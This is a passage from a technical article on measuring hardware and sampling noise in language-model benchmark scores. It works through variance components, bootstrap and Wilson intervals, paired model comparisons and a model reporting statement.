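Fang and colleagues mainly study LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, two diffusion language models with 8 billion parameters. These models start from masked text and fill in many tokens in parallel over a series of steps. The researchers compare four H100 GPUs with four A100s, and compare the number formats FP16, BF16 and INT8, keeping seeds and software versions fixed. An appendix repeats the experiments on two ordinary models, Llama 2 7B (replaced by its code version for one programming test) and Qwen2.5-7B.

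Changing the GPU type altered average scores on three multiple-choice tests by less than half a point for all four models. It altered scores on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, by 3.0 to 3.7 points, or five or six problems.

The paper argues that such averages hide much larger changes on single questions. As evidence, it cites "sample-level" standard deviations, typically between 0.30 and 0.50. These figures mostly reflect the model getting some questions right and others wrong. Scores of 0 and 1 that average 0.78 have a standard deviation of 0.41 on any hardware. Llama 2 has exactly that standard deviation on PIQA when only the temperature changes, even though its average score stays the same.

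The paper's examples and flip rates are better evidence. On three science questions, LLaDA chose one wrong answer in INT8 and a different wrong answer in both BF16 and FP16, so the score stayed the same. The measured flip rates show that predictions also changed with batch size, but the paper doesn't report flip rates for GPU type or number format.

It is possible to work out how many marks changed with the GPU type from the published figures. They fit the assumption that each sample-level standard deviation $s$ describes the questions' average marks over the two GPU types. A question whose mark changed has an average of 0.5, which narrows the spread. The number of changed marks among $N$ questions with an average score $\bar p$ is then

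$$M = 4N\left[\bar p(1-\bar p) - \frac{N-1}{N}s^2\right].$$

For Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, the average is 0.4817 and the standard deviation is 0.4322, which gives 42 changed marks. The formula yields a whole number, within rounding, for every model on both programming tests, which would be very unlikely if the assumption were wrong.

| Model | HumanEval: marks changed of 164 | HumanEval: net change | MBPP: marks changed of 500 | MBPP: net change |
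|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 5 | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 16 | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 | 6 | 76 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 6 | 96 | 8 |

On this reading, the paper's main claim holds for programming. Qwen2.5-7B's result changed on a quarter of the HumanEval problems, but its score moved by less than 4 points. On the multiple-choice tests, between 0.5% and 2.5% of marks changed.

The same calculation suggests that changing the batch size or number format affects results about as much as changing the GPU type. For Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, each change altered the marks on about a quarter of the problems. Two independently sampled answers would receive different marks about as often if the chances of success follow Wang's beta distribution. The programming runs may therefore have sampled their answers, with each change of setup leading to different random draws. If so, the changed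 marks mostly reflect answer-sampling variance and are of little use for estimating numeric noise as a separate component.

We can test the net changes for a common shift, as with Pape and colleagues' optimizations. If each of the $M$ changed results is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{M}$. For Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation is 6.5 problems on HumanEval and 9.8 on MBPP. The observed net changes of 6 and 8 are within one standard deviation, so they give no evidence of a common shift. Llama 2's net changes give no such evidence either.

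LLaDA 1.5 on MBPP is the exception. Of its 24 changed marks, 20 went one way and 4 the other, a net change of 3.2 points. An imbalance this large would arise by chance in about one in 650 comparisons, so the chance of at least one among the study's 20 combinations of model and test is about 3%. This is the clearest hint in these data of a common shift between GPU types, but it comes from a diffusion model and a single pair of setups. Repeating the comparison on several servers of each type would show whether the shift persists.

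## Building the confidence interval and comparing two models

The same 6,400 answers can give a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1 point or almost ±5 points, depending on which variance terms are included. Both intervals can be correct because they support different claims, so the evaluator has to decide what to claim before choosing the terms.

### Five steps for one score

1. State the claim. It covers either the test's own questions or similar ones, and either the configurations in the experiment or similar ones.
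2. Keep the variance terms that belong to the claim. The answer-sampling term always stays. The question term stays if the claim extends to similar questions, the common-shift term if it extends to similar configurations, and the question-specific term if it extends to either.
3. Estimate each of these terms from the mean squares. If the data can't supply one, borrow a value from another experiment or try a range.
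4. Add the terms and take the square root.
5. Choose the degrees of freedom, which determine how many standard errors the interval extends on each side.

Take the invented components again, with 200 questions, 4 configurations and 8 answers per cell. For a claim about similar questions on similar configurations, all four terms stay:

$$\frac{0.118}{200}+\frac{0.00004}{4}+\frac{0.002}{800}+\frac{0.090}{6400}=0.000617.$$

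The standard error is 2.48 points. Without the common shift it would be 2.46.

A shortcut to the second figure is to average the 32 answers to each question, take the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divide by √200. The spread of those averages already includes every term except the common shift, so only $\sigma_g^2/4$ remains to be added to the square of the result.

The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the standard error is precisely known. If the standard error is estimated from few independent values, the multiplier should come from Student's t distribution, which gives 3.18 for 3 degrees of freedom. This applies to claims about these 200 questions on similar configurations, because the standard error then comes from the spread of just four averages. That standard error is 0.52 points, so the interval extends 1.6 points on each side. With a multiplier of 1.96, it would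 extend only 1.0 point and would contain the true value about 86% of the time.

When the variance combines several mean squares, Satterthwaite's approximation gives the effective degrees of freedom. For the claim about similar questions and similar configurations, the estimated variance is $(MS_q+MS_g-MS_h)/NCK$, and

$$\nu=\frac{(MS_q+MS_g-MS_h)^2}{MS_q^2/199+MS_g^2/3+MS_h^2/597}\approx 182.$$

| Claim | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval |
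|---|---|---|---|
| These questions, these configurations | 0.38 points | 5,600 | ±0.7 points |
| These questions, similar configurations | 0.52 points | 3 | ±1.6 points |
| Similar questions, these configurations | 2.46 points | 199 | ±4.9 points |
| Similar questions, similar configurations | 2.48 points | 182 | ±4.9 points |

With 10,000 questions instead of 200, the common shift would account for nearly half of the variance in the last row. The standard error would fall to 0.47 points and the effective degrees of freedom to about 14, so the interval would extend 1.0 point on each side of the estimate.

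These figures use the true size of the common shift, which an evaluator would not know. Using the earlier upper limit of 3.8 points in the sum for 200 questions raises the standard error from 2.48 to 3.1 points, and an evaluator should report the higher figure too.

### Resampling questions and configurations

The bootstrap, an alternative to the formula, resamples the data with replacement, recalculates the score each time and uses the standard deviation of those scores as the standard error. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. Crossing questions with configurations makes the sampling scheme complicated, and some tests use scores that aren't simple averages.

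*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes a version for data in a table. For an evaluation, each row is a question, each column a configuration, and each cell holds the answers to one question on one configuration. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 200 questions with replacement.
2. Separately draw four configurations with replacement.
3. Keep the cells where the chosen questions and configurations meet, then average them. A question drawn twice and a configuration drawn three times contribute their shared cell six times.
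4. Repeat several thousand times and take the standard deviation of the averages.

Resampling only the questions misses the common shift because every resampled data set contains the same four configurations in equal proportions. The average of their common shifts never changes, so it can't add to the spread. Drawing individual answers as if they were all independent is far worse, because it also breaks up the 32 answers that share a question. The table shows the average standard error each method would give with the invented components.

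| What the evaluator resamples | 200 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 0.57 points | 0.08 points |
| Questions | 2.46 points | 0.35 points |
| Questions and configurations | 2.52 points | 0.45 points |
| Correct value | 2.48 points | 0.47 points |

Resampling both factors gives approximately the right variance. With four configurations, it captures only three quarters of the common-shift variance on average and counts the noise within cells about two and a half times, so the two errors act in opposite directions. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed random effects.

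With only four configurations, the bootstrap also has little to resample. One resample in 64 contains the same configuration four times, and none contains a configuration more extreme than those the evaluator tried. It is therefore safer to multiply the bootstrap standard error by the appropriate t value than to read the interval's ends from the resampled scores. With a single configuration, every resample contains that same configuration, so the bootstrap cannot estimate the variance between configurations.

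*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two crossed factors, so an evaluator could resample prompts as well. One of its approximations requires that no single level of a factor hold a large share of the data. With four configurations, each holds a quarter of the data, so the approximation may not hold.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) studies copies of the language model BERT trained from different random seeds and introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples seeds and test examples together. To compare two models, the paired design uses the same resampled seeds and examples for both. If the models do not share seeds, the procedure draws seeds separately for each one. An evaluator can apply the same procedure with configurations in place of seeds.

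### An interval from a single configuration

An evaluator with only one machine can't estimate the common shift but can show how much an assumed shift would increase the standard error. The table does this for a run on one configuration. The middle column also needs a borrowed variance for the question-specific shifts, and here it uses the invented value of 0.002.

| Assumed standard deviation of the common shift | 200 questions, 8 answers, similar questions | Same design, these questions only | 10,000 questions, 1 answer, similar questions |
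|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.56 points | 0.81 points | 0.46 points |
| 0.3 points | 2.58 points | 0.87 points | 0.55 points |
| 0.6 points | 2.63 points | 1.01 points | 0.75 points |
| 1.0 point | 2.75 points | 1.29 points | 1.10 points |

The best outside estimate would come from running a similar model on the same test under several configurations and saving the answer to each question. Published standard deviations across configurations are less suitable because they include independent flips on single questions, which the usual standard error already covers. For example, Yuan and colleagues' standard deviation of 1.04 points for R1-Qwen on MATH500 could serve as a high assumption for the common shift, but it would probably be too large as a best guess. It also comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on two GPU types.

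An evaluator who distrusts all the available estimates can instead work backwards from the conclusion. Suppose a model needs 68% to meet some requirement and scores 70% on 10,000 questions, with a usual standard error of 0.46 points. The 2-point margin stays significant as long as the full standard error is below 2/1.96, or 1.02 points. That leaves room for a common shift with a standard deviation of

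$$\sqrt{1.02^2-0.46^2}\approx 0.9 \text{ points}.$$

Readers can then judge whether a shift of that size is plausible. On a 200-question test, the same margin would not be significant even without numeric noise.

### Small tests need a different interval

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the normal-theory interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues accept the interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but find that it is usually far too narrow on small ones. They recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods and provide a Python library for the Bayesian ones.

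If a model gets 30 out of 30 questions right, the formula $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$ gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it gets 28 right, the interval runs from 84.4% to 102.3%. The formula estimates the spread from the observed score, so a lucky run looks better and more precise than it should. For a model with a true score of 90%, the nominal 95% interval from 30 questions contains the true score only 81% of the time.

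The Wilson interval, a standard frequentist alternative, calculates the spread from each candidate score instead. It contains every value $p$ for which

$$|\bar s-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100% for 30 right answers out of 30, and from 78.7% to 98.2% for 28 out of 30. If the true score is 90%, the Wilson interval from a 30-question test contains it 97% of the time. The choice between the Wilson and normal intervals matters less for larger tests and for scores closer to 50%. With 140 right answers out of 200, the Wilson interval is 63.3% to 75.9%, and the normal interval is 63.6% to 76.4%.

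On very small tests, switching to a better interval usually helps more than adding a term for hardware. R1-Qwen solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME'24 problems on the six A100 configurations described earlier. The Wilson interval for 11 correct answers runs from 22% to 54%, so it includes the best configuration's score of 53%.

The Wilson formula assumes one right-or-wrong answer per question. If there are several answers per question, the evaluator can average them within each question and compute a t interval from the averages, or fit a hierarchical Bayesian model when many averages are close to 0 or 1.

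### The variance of a paired difference

Suppose models A and B answer the same $N$ questions on the same $C$ configurations, with $K$ independent answers per cell from each model. Subtracting one model's score from the other's, question by question, gives a difference with the same four parts as a single score:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_A-\bar s_B)=\frac{\omega^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{dg}^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_{dh}^2}{NC}+\frac{\sigma_{eA}^2+\sigma_{eB}^2}{NCK}.$$

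In the first term, $\omega^2$ is Miller's symbol for the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. It equals the sum of the two models' question variances minus twice the covariance of their expected scores. If both models score low on the same questions, the covariance is large and most of the question variance cancels. The variance from answer sampling doesn't cancel, because each model's answers are sampled separately.

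The second term is the model-by-configuration term. It comes from the difference between the two models' common shifts. If both have the same variance $\sigma_g^2$ and a correlation of $r$ across configurations, then

$$\sigma_{dg}^2=2(1-r)\,\sigma_g^2.$$

The common shift cancels completely only when $r$ is 1, meaning that both models ran on the same configuration and responded to it in the same way. When they ran on separately chosen configurations, $r$ is 0 and the term is twice the variance of a single model's shift. Sharing a configuration doesn't guarantee a high correlation. In the GPQA reversal described earlier, for example, moving from transformers to LMDeploy lowered Qwen3 4B by half a point and raised DeepSeek R1 Distill by 2.5 points.

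Let $\omega^2$ be 0.03, which with the invented question variance of 0.118 means a correlation of 0.87 between the models' expected scores across questions. Each model gives 8 answers to each of 200 questions, and their question-specific shifts are independent. If both models run on one setup and respond alike, the variance is

$$\frac{0.03}{200}+\frac{2\times0.002}{200}+\frac{2\times0.090}{1600}=0.0002825,$$

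and the standard error of the difference is 1.68 points. On two separately chosen setups, the variance rises by 2 × 0.00004 and the standard error becomes 1.90 points. It would also be 1.90 on a single shared setup if the two models' responses were unrelated.

The usual paired calculation gives the 1.68. The evaluator averages each model's 8 answers to each question, subtracts one average from the other, and divides the standard deviation of the 200 differences by √200. As with a single score, the result already includes question-specific numeric noise. If the correct standard error is 1.90, an evaluator who uses 1.68 will find a significant difference between equally good models about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

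Spreading the same number of answers over several shared setups removes most of this uncertainty. With two answers per question on each of four setups, the standard error is 1.64 points if the setup affects both models alike and 1.70 if its effects on them are unrelated, so the evaluator no longer needs to know which is true.

### The smallest detectable difference

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.3 points on one setup and 3.7 on two. A true difference of exactly 3.3 points on one setup would reach significance only half the time, so an evaluator planning an experiment needs a larger figure. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, Miller's formula multiplies the standard error by 2.80 (1.96 + 0.84), which gives a smallest detectable difference of 4.7 points on one setup and 5.3 on two.

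Miller's formula has no configuration term, so it implies that enough questions can reveal any difference, however small. With one separate setup for each model and the invented common shifts, the smallest detectable difference can't fall below

$$2.80\times\sqrt{2\times0.00004}\approx 2.5\text{ points},$$

even with unlimited questions. Going lower requires more setups, or a shared setup to which both models respond alike.

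Miller's worked example takes two models whose expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5. It gives $\omega^2$ as 1/9, but these inputs give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. If there is no answer-sampling variance, anyone planning from this example would therefore need about 730 questions to detect a 3-point difference, instead of the published 969.

### What pairing and averaging achieve

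Wang measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers each question once, the standard error of the paired difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This holds for the invented components, which give standard errors of 3.27 points for the paired difference and 3.24 points for a single score with 200 questions and one answer each.

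Wang also finds that answer sampling usually adds more noise to a paired difference than the choice of questions does. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so pairing removes much of the question variance but none of the answer-sampling variance. On MATH500, the standard error due to questions is typically less than half that due to answer sampling. Averaging several answers per question therefore helps much more in a paired comparison than for a single score. Wang illustrates the gain on the 164 questions of HumanEval, for models that score about 50%.

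| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Another example compares two training runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Their scores differed by 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison of single answers, and by 3.5 when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

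Common shifts matter more as these methods reduce the other noise. If the two HumanEval models ran on separate setups with the invented common shifts, the last row's standard error would rise from 1–2 points to 1.3–2.2, and the required difference from 2–4 points to 2.6–4.3. The same shifts would barely change the first row.

Wang warns that with enough averaging, even a tiny but consistent difference becomes significant, so evaluators also need a separate standard for how large a difference matters. Hardware can produce such a difference even when the model stays the same. If an evaluator compared a model with itself on two setups, using 200 questions and 1,000 answers to each question on each setup, the usual paired test would report a significant difference more than a third of the time under the invented components. The difference in expected scores would be real, but the setups would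 have caused it. Running this comparison is a useful check before crediting a small lead to the better model.

An evaluator needs an estimate of $\omega^2$ to plan the number of answers per question. The raw spread of question averages overestimates it because each average still contains some answer-sampling noise. In the example with 8 answers, the variance of the differences is 0.0565, of which 0.0225 is answer noise. Subtracting that noise leaves 0.034, the sum of $\omega^2$ and the variance from question-specific shifts. Wang found that with five answers per question on MATH500, skipping this correction left a typical error of 70% in the estimated question variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

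Small tests need a correction in paired comparisons too. When each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, only the questions on which they disagree provide evidence about which model is better. Suppose that on a 30-question test, model A alone gets 9 questions right and model B alone gets 2 right. The normal approximation divides the lead of 7 by √11 and gives a p-value of 0.035. The exact sign test, which treats the 11 disagreements as fair coin tosses, gives 0.065. A lead of 23 points is therefore not quite significant at the 5% level, even before allowing for hardware noise.

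### Error bars in two 2026 benchmarks

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR conference, lists hardware nondeterminism as one cause of unstable scores and says that statistical methods have been adopted unevenly. Two recent benchmarks show how papers that report uncertainty handle it.

In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether models can count objects in 1,586 images that contain misleading details, such as a reflection or a printed number. They ran six models three times under each of three prompt conditions. The 18 standard deviations, one for each model and condition, range from 0.04 to 1.26 points, and pooling them gives 0.70 points with 36 degrees of freedom. They therefore treat two single runs as different only if the scores differ by at least 1.93 points, which is about 1.96 × √2 × 0.70.

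Answer sampling alone could easily produce the pooled figure. If the marks on different images vary independently, the ceiling for these scores is about 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues state that their threshold covers sampling variation but not implementation variation, which they did not measure. They suggest that runs with controlled seeds would put a limit on implementation variation, but those runs would also have to change the configuration.

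The 1.93-point threshold also doesn't account for variation from the choice of images, so it applies only to claims about this image set. None of these omissions undermines the paper's main result, that telling a model which detail to watch for raises its accuracy by 12 to 22 points, but they would matter for a claim that one model beats another by 2 points.

Wang criticizes the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on variation between runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* instead builds its intervals by resampling test items 10,000 times. For object tracking, it resamples whole tracks rather than single video frames, because frames from the same track are strongly correlated. The paper warns against using the spread between seeds as a confidence interval. On event verification, which has 163 items, Qwen3-VL-8B's score had a standard deviation of 0.31 points across three greedy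 runs, but its 95% interval was ±7.6 points.

The paper says that its intervals cover only the choice of items, not changes of prompt or decoding configuration. They also omit hardware shifts that affect all items, which could matter for its closest comparisons. On a task that involves locating objects from a description, Qwen3.5 9B scored 77.16 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 75.78. Combining their intervals as if the scores were independent gives the 1.38-point lead a standard error of 0.64 points, which makes it just significant. Adding a model-by-configuration term with a standard deviation of 0.3 points would make the lead non-significant. The two models can't share a configuration, since outsiders can use Gemini only through Google's service. A paired analysis of the item scores would probably reduce the standard error, so the lead could remain significant despite such a shift.

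### A statement to publish with the score

A report can briefly state which sources of variation its intervals cover. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, distinguishes variation from the choice of items, from repeated runs, and from prompts or scoring methods. It states that its intervals, which come from 2,000 resamples of its 225 short scenarios, cover only the first, and it reports agreement between repeated runs separately. A similar statement could include the configuration as a fourth source.

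An evaluator with only one setup should say that the interval does not account for differences between setups, and give the standard error under an assumed shift. In the example with 200 questions and 8 answers each, a common shift of 1 point would raise the standard error from 2.56 to 2.75 points. For the full example with four setups, where both models give 8 answers per question on each setup and their common shifts are unrelated, the statement could read as follows.

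> Model A scores 70.0% on this 200-question test (standard error 2.5 points, 95% confidence interval 65.1% to 74.9%). The score averages 8 answers to each question on each of four setups (one A100, one L40S, one H100 and one H200). All four use [engine and version], BF16, temperature 0.7, the same prompt and a maximum batch size of 32, with a separate recorded seed for every answer. The interval covers the choice of questions, the random sampling of answers, and differences between setups of this kind. It does not cover other prompts, engines, number formats or decoding settings, or errors in grading. The estimated standard deviation of the common shift between setups is 0.6 points, but with only four setups it could be as high as 3.8. Model B answered the same questions on the same setups, and Model A leads by 5.0 points (standard error 1.4 points, 95% confidence interval 2.1 to 7.9). The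 interval for the lead allows for each setup affecting the two models differently. The marks for every question, answer and setup are at [location].
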